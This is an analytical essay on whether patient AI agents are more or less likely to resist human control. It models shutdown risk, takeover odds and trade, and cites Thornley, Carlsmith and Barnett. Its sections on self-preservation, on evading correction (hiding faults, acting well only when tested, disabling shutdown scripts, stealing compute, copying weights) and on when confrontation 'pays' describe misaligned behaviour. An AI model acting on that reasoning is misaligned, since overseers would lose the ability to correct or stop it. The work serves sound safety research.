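# Whether long planning horizons in AI agents reduce conflict with humans

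## What a long horizon is, and what counts as conflict over control

In economics and game theory, patience is the weight a decision-maker gives to later payoffs compared with present ones. AI agents are AI systems that choose and carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The people who build and run these agents keep the power to correct, retrain, stop or replace them. An agent whose goals differ from theirs might have reason to resist, and the strength of that reason depends partly on how patient the agent is.

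A long planning horizon could plausibly make an AI agent either less or more likely to resist human control. An agent that cares about the distant future has a lot to lose from a fight, because if it fails, its operators will probably shut it down and it will lose everything it could have achieved later. It can also wait longer for a bargain. But it has a lot to gain too, because if it wins, nobody can stop it afterwards, and it values the benefits far into the future. Whether the potential loss or the potential gain grows faster as the horizon lengthens depends on the agent's odds of winning, what it can expect if it doesn't fight, and what happens while it waits.

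### Five meanings of "long horizon"

"Long horizon" can refer to at least five properties of an agent. The agent may value the future, which economists express with a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one period ahead. It may plan far ahead, working out the consequences of its actions many steps later. It may have goals about outcomes beyond its current task. It may expect to survive, in the sense of still being able to act later. Or it may be able to complete long tasks that take a skilled person days.

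Suppose an agent has to move a hospital's patient records to a new database, a job that would take an engineer forty hours. The agent gets credit for each fault it repairs, cares only about the next repair and never plans more than a step or two ahead. It knows its operators will delete it on Friday. It fixes faults as they turn up and finishes the job. This agent can complete a long task but has none of the other four properties.

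Each of these features can change separately. If the agent can work out that a badly chosen patient number in step 3 will break the billing system in step 200, it plans far ahead, but it has no reason to act on that prediction while it cares only about the next repair. If δ rises to nearly 1, the agent will work an extra hour today to save two on Thursday, but it gives no weight to anything after Friday as long as its goal ends with the final test. If its goal is instead for the hospital's records to be accurate in ten years, it cares about a period after it expects to be deleted. If the deletion is cancelled and the agent is allowed to run for a decade, it expects to survive but may still care only about the next repair.

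An agent may have a ten-year goal but be due for deletion on Friday. Simple theories of patience don't handle this case well, because the effect of deletion depends on what the agent values. If its payoffs stop when it stops, nothing that happens after Friday matters to it. But if it values states of the world, it still cares just as much about the distant future, and it has a reason to act before Friday because it can't influence that future after it is deleted.

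### Effective discounting

An agent with discount factor δ that receives a payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, values the whole stream at 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ). This sum is a rule of thumb for the agent's effective horizon, which is 10 periods when δ = 0.9 and 100 when δ = 0.99. Payoffs beyond this horizon still count. The share of the total value that lies beyond the first N periods is δ^N, so when δ = 0.9, about 35% of the value lies beyond period 10. How long the horizon is in calendar time depends on the length of a period. A discount factor of 0.99 per day gives an effective horizon of 100 days and compounds to less than 0.03 over a year, while 0.99 per year gives an effective horizon of 100 years.

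Next, add a hazard, h: the chance in each period that operators shut the agent down, retrain it or replace it. Suppose that h is constant, that nothing the agent does affects it, and that the agent's payoffs end when it loses its ability to act. A payoff t periods ahead then arrives with probability (1−h)^t, and its value today is δ^t(1−h)^t. The agent acts as if it faced no hazard and had a discount factor of δ(1−h). Its effective horizon, in periods, is 1/(1−δ(1−h)):

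| δ | h = 0 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 9.9 |

With a 10% hazard, raising the discount factor δ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the effective horizon by less than one period. The effective horizon cannot exceed 1/h, however patient the agent's values are. So an agent with very patient values can still act impatiently because its operators replace it often.

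The table also shows why an agent might contest control. At δ = 0.99, an agent that could remove a 5% shutdown hazard would raise the value of its future from 16.8 to 100, about sixfold. At δ = 0.9, removing the hazard raises it only from 6.9 to 10. Removing the off switch is therefore worth far more to the patient agent, before subtracting whatever it would lose in the attempt.

The value of h depends on what counts as "the agent". A single session may last an hour. But if the goals are stored in the trained weights (the numerical parameters that many copies of a model share), then money or computing power that the model secures in one session can serve later sessions with the same goals. The relevant hazard is then the chance that developers retire or retrain the weights, which could be much lower than the chance that someone ends a session.

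### Task time horizon

The ability to complete long tasks is the best measured of the five properties, and people easily mistake it for the others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, introduced the task time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. At an 80% success rate, the same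 model's horizon is about 4 hours, according to the commentator Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds tasks that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as much longer and more open-ended. The Newsroom America article also reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

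METR's figure doesn't measure how much a model cares about the future. METR explains that it describes how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model that succeeds at a 16-hour task would get the same result whether or not it cared about the state of the world next year. Longer jobs probably do lead to longer-range goals indirectly, because a developer who wants an agent to make money over the coming year has to train it towards outcomes at least a year away. But this is only a reason to expect the agent to care about the period its job covers, which is far shorter than the whole future.

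Task horizons also matter because an agent needs ability to carry out a plan against its operators. The headline figures may overstate that ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in real research work inside the company, agents succeeded in October on 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours and on 35% of those that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam puts the 80% horizon on such internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he adjusted upward, and about nine minutes at Google. A long covert campaign would probably resemble this messy work more than a tidy benchmark task, though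 a quick break-in might not.

### Grades of conflict

An AI agent contests control when it does anything to prevent humans from correcting, stopping or replacing it. It can disagree with the people in charge of it without contesting control. For example, if the hospital agent warns the managers that a change they ordered will corrupt the records, but then makes the change, the managers still have the final say.

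Evading correction does meet that definition. The agent might conceal a fault that would lead to its retraining, behave well only when it detects a test, or quietly disable the script that shuts it down. It goes further if it covertly gathers resources to escape its operators' control, for instance by taking computing time without permission, stealing money or placing copies of its weights on outside servers. In an open attack, it uses force, sabotage or its hold over important systems to take control from people who now know they are in a conflict.

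Patience affects these forms of conflict differently. It could make an agent less inclined to attack openly but more inclined to steal resources. A person with thirty years to reform a government may sensibly spend the first five getting rich. Similarly, an agent on a two-year project could gain by spending its first days covertly acquiring extra computing power, while an agent with an afternoon's job would not have enough time to benefit. The fear of losing everything deters open attack, which the operators are certain to notice, much more than it deters a theft they will probably never discover.

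One grade of conflict can also turn into another. An agent that wants only a little more freedom, or slightly better odds of survival, may end up in an open contest without having planned one. Lawful influence is harder to classify. An AI that persuades people to hand over authority has not contested control if they agree freely, but it may later be able to refuse when they want it back.

### How much horizon power-seeking needs

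An agent with a short enough horizon has no reason to seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argued that the most typically dangerous systems pursue long-term objectives, because a long horizon leaves time to gain power and use it. It can also justify temporary sacrifices, such as appearing well behaved to get deployed. Carlsmith later made this a condition, which he calls an adequate temporal horizon. The agent must care about consequences far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to serve its goals. An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that would take longer.

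Suppose a takeover would need 50 periods. An agent with an effective discount factor of 0.9 gives a payoff that far away a weight of about 0.005, so it has almost no interest in what comes after the takeover. At 0.99, the weight is about 0.6. But the horizon an agent needs for a takeover to be attractive depends on its ability as well as its values. If a more capable agent could finish in 10 periods, the weight at 0.9 rises to about 0.35, and a horizon that was once short enough to be safe no longer is. Carlsmith raised this caveat in 2022 and added that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time.

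Carlsmith also considers the need for a long enough horizon a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Training an agent on year-long projects gives reason to expect that it will care about what happens over about a year. Whether a year is long enough depends on how quickly an AI could take over.

An agent will seek power in this way only if its horizon is long enough and it expects to do better by trying than by cooperating. Agents with very short horizons have no motive for conflict, so conflict cannot decline steadily as horizons lengthen. The optimist has to hold that, once an agent's horizon is long enough for a takeover to be worth considering, lengthening it further makes conflict less likely.

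### The claim under test

That view rests on three premises:

1. A patient agent loses little by waiting.
2. A patient agent loses much by fighting.
3. Waiting leads to a settlement and not to a later fight.

If all three hold, a patient agent is less likely to contest control than an impatient one in the same position.

The premise about waiting is almost true by definition when delay only postpones payoffs. Postponing a stream of payoffs by one period reduces its value by the fraction 1−δ, which is 10% for δ = 0.9 and 1% for δ = 0.99. If the agent also faces a 5% chance of shutdown in each period, waiting one period with δ = 0.99 reduces the value by about 6%, mostly because of the shutdown risk. The loss would be larger still if an opportunity were closing, whatever the value of δ.

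An agent with a long planning horizon has a large future to lose if it fights humans for control and is defeated, and models of shutdown define this loss precisely. The loss can deter the agent only if defeat is a real possibility and the peaceful future is worth something by the agent's own standards. An agent that expects its operators to retrain its goals away next month, for example, has little left to protect by behaving well. A long horizon also increases what the agent could gain by winning, so the possible loss can deter it only if it outweighs that gain.

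The premise about settlement differs because it concerns what the two sides do in the meantime, and the definition of δ does not guarantee it. The theory of repeated games offers some support, since expecting to deal with each other again can make cooperation worthwhile for both sides. But a patient agent might also wait because its chance of winning is improving. Until it acts, it could behave just like an agent that has settled for good. A long record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence for the premise unless the agent had a worthwhile chance to fight and passed it up.

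## Why valuing the future can sustain cooperation

The best-known argument that patience promotes cooperation comes from the theory of repeated games. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both cheat.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a company has a weekly arrangement with its AI agent. The agent does careful work, and in return the company lets it use spare computing time for a project of its own. Each week the agent can cheat by doing shoddy work, and the company can cheat by withholding the computing time. Neither learns what the other has done until the week is over.

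Game theorists write the four possible payoffs as T, R, P and S. If both sides cooperate, each gets the reward R, say 3. If both cheat, each gets the punishment P, say 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets the temptation payoff T, say 5, and the other gets the sucker's payoff S, say 0.

If the two deal with each other only once, the agent should cheat. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the company cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the company cheats. The company can reason the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. In theory, agreeing on a fixed number of weeks doesn't help. In the last week neither side has any future dealings to lose, so both will cheat. That makes cooperating pointless in the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

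Cooperation can survive when nobody knows which week will be the last. The simplest strategy that supports it is permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other side cheats and then cheating forever. If the company follows this strategy, the agent can cooperate every week, which is worth R/(1−δ). Or it can cheat, which brings T now and P in every later week, worth T + δP/(1−δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

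R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. An agent that cheats gains 2 this week and loses 2 in every later week, so cheating looks worse the more the agent cares about later weeks.

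A high risk of replacement weakens this incentive. An agent with δ = 0.99 and a 10% chance of replacement each week acts as if its discount factor were 0.891. That is still well above the cooperation threshold of 0.5, but the threshold would be higher if retaliation hurt less. For example, if the payoff from mutual cheating were 2.8 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 0.91. The agent would then cheat, although it would cooperate if it faced no risk of replacement.

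The company must also value the future enough to meet the threshold. If it plans to retire the model next month, it has little reason to keep its side of the arrangement, however patient the agent is.

### What the folk theorem establishes

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to a much larger set of outcomes. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, threats of retaliation can sustain any feasible pattern of play that gives each player more, on average, than it could guarantee for itself. Such a pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

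In the example, either side can guarantee itself 1 by always cheating. Patient players can therefore sustain full cooperation, which gives each 3. But they can also sustain an arrangement in which the agent cooperates every week and the company only every other week. The agent then averages 1.5 and the company 4. The agent accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because neither side gains by being the only one to cooperate.

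So the theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will cooperate or that the terms will be fair if they do.

Patience also helps by making it more worthwhile to test whether the other side can be trusted. Suppose the agent thinks the company either follows permanent retaliation or always cheats. If the agent cooperates in the first week and the company cheats, the agent gets 0 instead of 1 that week and can cheat from then on, so it loses only 1 by testing. If the company reciprocates, then at δ = 0.9 the agent gains 16, the difference between 30 from continued cooperation and 14 from cheating from the start. The agent should therefore try cooperating even if it sees only a 6% chance that the company will reciprocate. This threshold is about 0.5% at δ = 0.99 and 50% at δ = 0.6.

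I think this is a better argument for the optimist than the folk theorem, since it gives a patient agent a reason to move first. But it depends on the test being low risk, and an agent that could be deleted for revealing what it wants would risk far more than a brief setback.

### Experiments with people

People cooperate more when they expect to meet again. In the best-known demonstration, Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether a pair would play again. The chance of continuing was 0, ½ or ¾, and the students knew which applied. Each student played up to ten games under each condition and never met the same partner twice. Excluding the first three games, in which they were still learning, the students cooperated in about 9% of their choices when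 the chance of another round was 0, 27% when it was ½ and 38% when it was ¾.

To check whether the length of the games alone could explain this, Dal Bó had other students play games of exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the random ones. In the fourth round, 35% of students cooperated if the game might continue, against 11% if they knew the round was the last. Even in the first round, when both groups could expect four rounds on average, 46% cooperated in the random games and 35% in the fixed ones. The students were responding to the prospect of future rounds, as the theory predicts.

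He also tested the threshold. The students used one of two payoff tables, for which the formula above gives thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45. With a continuation chance of ½, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only under the second table. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds under the second table and in 3% under the first.

These results support the theory's predictions about when cooperation rises, but the students still chose to cheat most of the time, even when the chance of continuing was ¾. Later experiments also found less cooperation than the theory allows. In a survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation chances. By their seventh game, people opened by cooperating 49% of the time where cooperation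 could be an equilibrium and 14% of the time where it could not. But in some of the games where it could be, hardly anyone cooperated. Cooperation was common only where it was the better choice even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

People responded much more strongly to the chance of continuation once they had practice. The survey estimates that raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% increases cooperation in the opening round by only about 13 percentage points in people's first game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. Applying these results to a struggle over control of AI calls for caution, because the two sides may not get that much practice.

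Cooperation in these experiments didn't depend much on kindness. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people's generosity in other games didn't predict whether they would cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and that most people seemed to cooperate because they expected to gain from it. If so, an AI with no affection for humans could have the same reason to cooperate. Researchers have since run repeated games with language models, but the experiments with people remain the most direct test of the theory.

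Most of these experiments, however, varied the chance that the game would end rather than how much people cared about the future, so they don't show that a patient person will cooperate more. Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, points out that people in these experiments usually collect all their money at the end of the session, so they have no delayed payoffs to discount. The survey's finding of no robust link between people's personal patience and their cooperation is therefore unsurprising.

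In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, Kim (2023) ran a more direct test. Students made all their choices in the laboratory but received the money for successive rounds either a week or a month apart. The monthly group, which therefore had a lower discount factor per round, cooperated less. Cooperation also rose when the first payment was delayed, which removes the extra weight people give to immediate money.

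But a second study in Kim's dissertation had people play one round a week online and found no relationship between their measured discount factors and how often they cooperated. People strongly drawn to immediate rewards did cooperate less. The weekly and monthly comparison is a better test of causation because it changed patience directly, whereas people who differ in patience also differ in other ways. Still, there is much less evidence that patience itself increases cooperation than that expecting to meet again does.

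### What retaliation needs

In all of these games, the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation. That threat works only if the victim would notice a breach and survive it able to retaliate, and if neither side has the power to end the game.

The first condition fails most obviously for the AI. If the company breaks its promise by deleting the agent or retraining its goals, the agent can't withhold its work next week. Other AI systems might learn of the broken promise and become less cooperative, but the company may not care, or may retrain them too. This is one reason some people propose protecting AI systems by law. For example, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights.

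As for noticing, patience can make up for quite poor monitoring. Suppose the company detects a given act of cheating with probability d, and retaliates permanently if it does. The agent gains T−R from cheating once. With probability d, it also loses R−P in every later week, which is worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. The threat therefore works when

d ≥ (1−δ)(T−R)/(δ(R−P))

With the payoffs above, the company has to catch about 11% of breaches to deter an agent with δ = 0.9, but only about 1% to deter one with δ = 0.99. This supports the optimist, since even occasional audits could keep a patient agent honest. But if the agent can hide its thefts so well that the company finds only one in a thousand, even an agent with δ = 0.99 will steal.

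The calculation also assumes that the company never mistakes an honest error for cheating. When information is unreliable, permanent retaliation works badly because a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. People seem to recognise this. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues had a computer reverse players' choices at random, usually one time in eight. Strategies that waited before punishing, or that forgave after a while, accounted for about 74% of behaviour, compared with 47% when the computer left choices unchanged. Leniency helps cooperation survive accidents, but it can also let a careful cheat pass off some thefts as mistakes.

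### When one side can end the game

The third condition matters most for a takeover. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that cheats has to face its victim again in the next round, but a successful takeover would leave the victim unable to respond.

The following example is an original illustration with invented numbers. An agent gets R in every period as long as it keeps the peace. It can instead attack, at a one-off cost C. The attack succeeds with chance q, in which case the agent gets W in every period from then on. If the attack fails, the agent gets nothing from then on. Peace is worth R/(1−δ) and an attack is worth qW/(1−δ) − C. Multiplying both by 1−δ shows that attacking is better when

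qW − (1−δ)C > R

Let W = 5, R = 3, q = 0.7 and C = 10. At δ = 0.9, the left side is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so the agent keeps the peace. At δ = 0.99, the left side is 3.5 − 0.1 = 3.4, which is more than 3, so the agent attacks. The table gives the total value of each option and the chance of winning above which the agent would attack.

| δ | Value of peace | Value of attack (q = 0.7) | Attacks if q exceeds |
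|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | −3 | never |
| 0.9 | 30 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 340 | 0.62 |

If defeated, the more patient agent would lose a future worth 300 instead of 30, but what it could win is also ten times larger. Attacking offers a 70% chance of gaining 2 per period and a 30% chance of losing 3 per period, for an average gain of 0.5 per period. The patient agent values enough future periods for that gain to exceed the 10 it gives up to attack, while the impatient agent does not.

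In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience discourages cheating because the partner can retaliate, so a gain now leads to losses later. But patience encourages an attack that could permanently disable an opponent, if the odds of success are good enough, because the losses come first and the gains come later.

This effect has a limit. As δ approaches 1, the one-off cost stops mattering and the condition becomes q > R/W, which is 0.6 in the example. An agent with an even chance of winning would therefore keep the peace however patient it was. If the war instead did permanent damage, so that victory was worth only 4 per period, qW would be 2.8 and even the most patient agent would prefer peace at 3. Patience therefore makes an agent readier to attack only when its expected payoff per period after a war, qW, exceeds the payoff from peace, R.

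### Trade instead of takeover

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, has made probably the strongest case that AIs usually won't try to take over. He grants that an AI may have goals very different from ours and may be tempted to hide them. But he argues that even an AI that could take over easily would have to compare doing so with working inside a system of trade, compromise and law, where it could get rich and spend its wealth on whatever it values.

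Barnett argues that war is worse for an AI than a settlement because it uses up resources and might end in defeat. Economists generally expect rational parties to prefer a settlement for these reasons. Barnett also argues that if humans would be easy to beat, as is commonly claimed, they are little threat to the AI, and it has little to gain by defeating them.

Barnett also doubts that any one AI will face humanity without other AIs around. Among people, companies and countries, one party rarely holds more than about 80% of the wealth or power. An AI that tried to take over would therefore have to defeat rival AIs as well as humans. Copies of one model might cooperate, but he expects different developers and training to produce AIs with different goals. He also expects AIs' ability to coordinate to improve gradually enough for people to notice.

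An AI that can't expect to win a conflict with humans can still pursue its goals by trading, seeking legal rights, or openly arguing for what it wants. Advocacy is especially relevant for an agent with long-term goals and a high risk of deletion, because its writings could keep influencing people after its operators deleted it.

In the attack condition, Barnett expects q to be low and R to be high. Humans can also change R. In the example, raising the agent's peaceful payoff from 3 to 3.5 would keep the peace at any δ below 1, because an attack is never worth more than 3.5 per period. Conceding the extra 0.5 could be much better for humans than facing a 70% chance of losing control altogether.

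Differences in patience could make such a deal easier to reach. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (2023), Agranov, Kim and Yariv studied people playing repeated coordination games, in which the players want to agree but prefer different agreements. When their discount factors differed widely, impatient players often took the higher payoffs first and patient players took them from then on. A patient AI might let humans have most of the benefits for the next few decades in return for more influence later. It is less clear whether humans should accept this trade, since it would give the AI the advantage in the long run.

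Critics reply that all of this depends on relative power. War destroys a lot compared with what people usually fight over, but it might destroy little compared with what an AI could do with an undisturbed future. If a war set the AI's plans back by fifty years, the delay would destroy about 39% of the value of victory at a discount factor of 0.99 per year, but only about 5% at 0.999. A very patient agent could therefore regard the losses from even a ruinous war as small.

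Humans might also remain a threat despite being weak, because they could build another AI with different goals. Barnett's comparison with people, companies and countries is open to challenge too. One could compare species instead, and humans don't usually settle their differences with other animals through trade and law.

Law protects the weaker side only if someone can enforce it. Groups with enough force have often seized what others owned, even when the owners' rights were well established. An AI might doubt that humans would let it keep a fortune, and humans might doubt that the AI would respect their property once they could no longer stop it.

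I find Barnett's argument convincing for an AI that is one of many with similar power. Its odds against everyone else would be poor, and patience would give it good reason to protect a valuable place in the existing order. The argument is much less convincing for an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, with a 95% chance of winning. If that AI were very patient and war did no lasting damage, it would choose peace only if peace gave it at least 95% of what it would get from victory.

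A settlement also has to last while the balance of power changes. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley had people bargain repeatedly over a resource, knowing that one side would become stronger. Raising the chance of future rounds made costly fights more common, the opposite of what Dal Bó found in the prisoner's dilemma.

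## Why a patient agent has more to lose from being shut down

In the earlier attack example, fighting could be worthwhile because victory brought more per period than peace. An agent may also have reason to fight when victory would bring it no more per period than it already gets, because winning would end the risk that its operators shut it down.

Operators may delete an agent however well it behaves, and the effective horizons calculated earlier show that a patient agent gains most from removing that risk. Fear of deletion can therefore give a patient agent more reason to resist humans, which weakens the optimist's case that long horizons reduce conflict.

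### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) tries to explain why it is hard to build a useful agent that people can also switch off. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with the button.

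The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose interfering doesn't sacrifice anything else the agent wants, and the agent doesn't mind interfering as such. Then, given some standard assumptions about rational choice, the agent will always try to prevent the press if it would rather keep running, and always try to cause it if it would rather shut down.

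The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have a preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either. Between runs of equal length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it were indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it would have to prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one. So each short run can tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of them.

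Interfering usually takes time or other resources, though. An agent that spends an hour disabling its off switch has an hour less for discovering facts, and this might be enough to make it leave the switch alone. The third theorem addresses this possibility, and its result depends on how patient the agent is.

Thornley writes each possible run as a list of payoffs, one per period, ending with "shutdown" if someone presses the button. For the fact-finding agent, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means six facts in period 1, two in period 2 and shutdown in period 3. He calls an agent minimally patient if there is at least one case in which both of these hold:

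⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ is better than ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩

⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ is better than ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

The symbol i is an earlier payoff and j is a later one. The symbols a, b and c are stretches of other payoffs that stay the same. In the first line, the agent gives up e early to get k times as much later. In the second, it turns down an extra e early because taking it would mean losing l times as much later.

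For example, suppose an agent expects to discover 50 facts today and 50 tomorrow. It would accept 10 fewer today for 20 more tomorrow, so it prefers ⟨40, 70⟩ to ⟨50, 50⟩. It would refuse 10 more today if that meant 20 fewer tomorrow, so it prefers ⟨50, 50⟩ to ⟨60, 30⟩. Now suppose someone plans to press the shutdown button tonight, which would leave the agent with ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that between any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. It must therefore rank ⟨50, 50⟩ against ⟨50, shutdown⟩. He also assumes that its preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. There are three possibilities:

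- If it prefers ⟨50, 50⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, it must also prefer ⟨40, 70⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will give up 10 facts today to avoid being shut down tonight.
- If it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 50⟩, it must also prefer ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨60, 30⟩. It will give up 10 facts today to make sure that someone does press the button.
- If it is indifferent, it will make both sacrifices.

In every case, the agent will give up something of value to influence whether the button is pressed. The theorem also assumes that the agent's preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent is indifferent between runs with the same payoffs and shutdown time.

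A more patient agent will give up more to avoid being shut down. If it discounts by δ, it will sacrifice any number of facts below 20δ today to gain 20 extra facts tomorrow. That limit is 10 facts at δ = 0.5, 18 at δ = 0.9 and 19.8 at δ = 0.99. These figures are minimums, since an agent that assigned no value to shutdown would be saving all of tomorrow's facts and so would give up more. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather have 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will sacrifice all 50 to prevent a shutdown. That seems like a low level of patience to expect of a useful research assistant.

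The theorem makes it hard to count on ordinary drawbacks to deter an agent from interfering with its shutdown button, because an agent needs patience to be useful, and patience makes it willing to accept those drawbacks. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will succeed, or that the drawbacks will be small enough to make trying worthwhile. It also leaves open whether the agent will try to prevent shutdown or cause it, though running longer helps with most jobs.

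### When confrontation pays

The single-author preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) calculates how much reward it would be worth an agent giving up to remove the risk of shutdown. In its central model, an agent gets a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. As long as it complies, there is a fixed chance h each period that its operators will shut it down for good. At any time it can confront them instead, which always succeeds. The agent loses that period's reward and a one-off amount C, then gets 1 per period forever with no risk of shutdown.

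Complying is worth 1/(1−δ(1−h)), the same sum as the effective horizon defined earlier. Confronting is worth δ/(1−δ) − C. The agent therefore does better by confronting when

δ/(1−δ) − C > 1/(1−δ(1−h))

If confronting is free apart from the lost period, so that C = 0, the agent confronts when its discount factor exceeds

δ* = (1−√h)/(1−h)

This simplifies to 1/(1+√h). The threshold is about 0.91 with a 1% hazard and about 0.99 with a 0.01% hazard. Lowering the hazard raises the threshold, but a patient enough agent always exceeds it.

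The formula also gives the highest cost that an agent would pay to be safe from shutdown, measured in periods of reward:

| δ | h = 0 | h = 0.001 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.91 | −0.17 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 8.01 | 48.75 | 89.83 |
| 0.999 | −1 | 498.75 | 908.01 | 989.09 |

An agent with δ = 0.99 and a 1% hazard would sacrifice up to 48.75 periods of reward to confront, almost as much as the 50.25 it expects from complying. At δ = 0.9, it wouldn't confront even without that sacrifice. When the hazard is zero, confronting loses exactly one period's reward however patient the agent is, because there is no risk to remove. So patience creates the incentive only when combined with a risk of shutdown.

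The preprint's general claims go further than its formulas support. Proposition 1 states that for almost all reward functions, a misaligned agent, meaning one that sees nothing wrong in disempowering humans, will gain by taking control. But in four of the six examples in Saklakov's table, confronting humans leaves the agent worse off. One of these examples has a very patient agent, with δ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, that faces a cost of 50. Under the preprint's formula, whether such an agent confronts its operators depends on the parameter values.

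In the model, the agent also gains nothing by waiting, so it either confronts at once or never does. The model's hazard is fixed, whatever the agent does. Saklakov separately considers how operators might respond if they expected an attack, but the formulas above describe only the agent's choice.

### If the attempt might fail

The assumption that confrontation always succeeds is easy to drop. Let q be the chance of winning, and suppose that an agent that loses gets nothing from then on. With C = 0, confronting is worth qδ/(1−δ), and the agent will try it if

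q > (1−δ)/(δ(1−δ(1−h)))

The table shows how good the agent's chances have to be:

| δ | h = 0 | h = 0.001 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never worth it | never worth it | never worth it |
| 0.99 | never worth it | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | never worth it | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | never worth it | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If an agent faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period and has a discount factor of δ = 0.99, it needs a slightly better than even chance of success for resistance to be worthwhile. At δ = 0.999, it needs only about a 9% chance, even though it would lose everything if it failed, because complying is worth 91 periods of reward and resisting successfully is worth 999.

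In the attack example in the previous section, the required chance of winning never fell below 0.6, however patient the agent was. Peace in that example lasted forever, so its value grew with patience as fast as the value of victory. Here the value of compliance can't exceed 1/h, or 100 periods at a 1% hazard, while the value of victory grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. This seriously weakens the argument that long horizons reduce conflict, because a patient agent has a lot to lose by fighting only if its operators would otherwise let it keep running.

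The extreme figures hold only if victory makes the agent perfectly safe, but rival AIs, accidents or humans regaining control might still stop it from operating. If a hazard of 0.2% per period remained after victory, the required chance of winning would level off at 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, as δ approached 1. At δ = 0.999, it would be about 0.27 instead of 0.09. An agent would therefore need fairly good odds unless it expected to be much safer in charge than under human control.

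Operators can also change the agent's choice by shutting it down less often. If they cut the shutdown hazard from 1% to 0.1%, an agent with δ = 0.999 will fight only if it has at least an even chance of winning. But they can't reduce the hazard to zero without giving up the ability to correct the agent.

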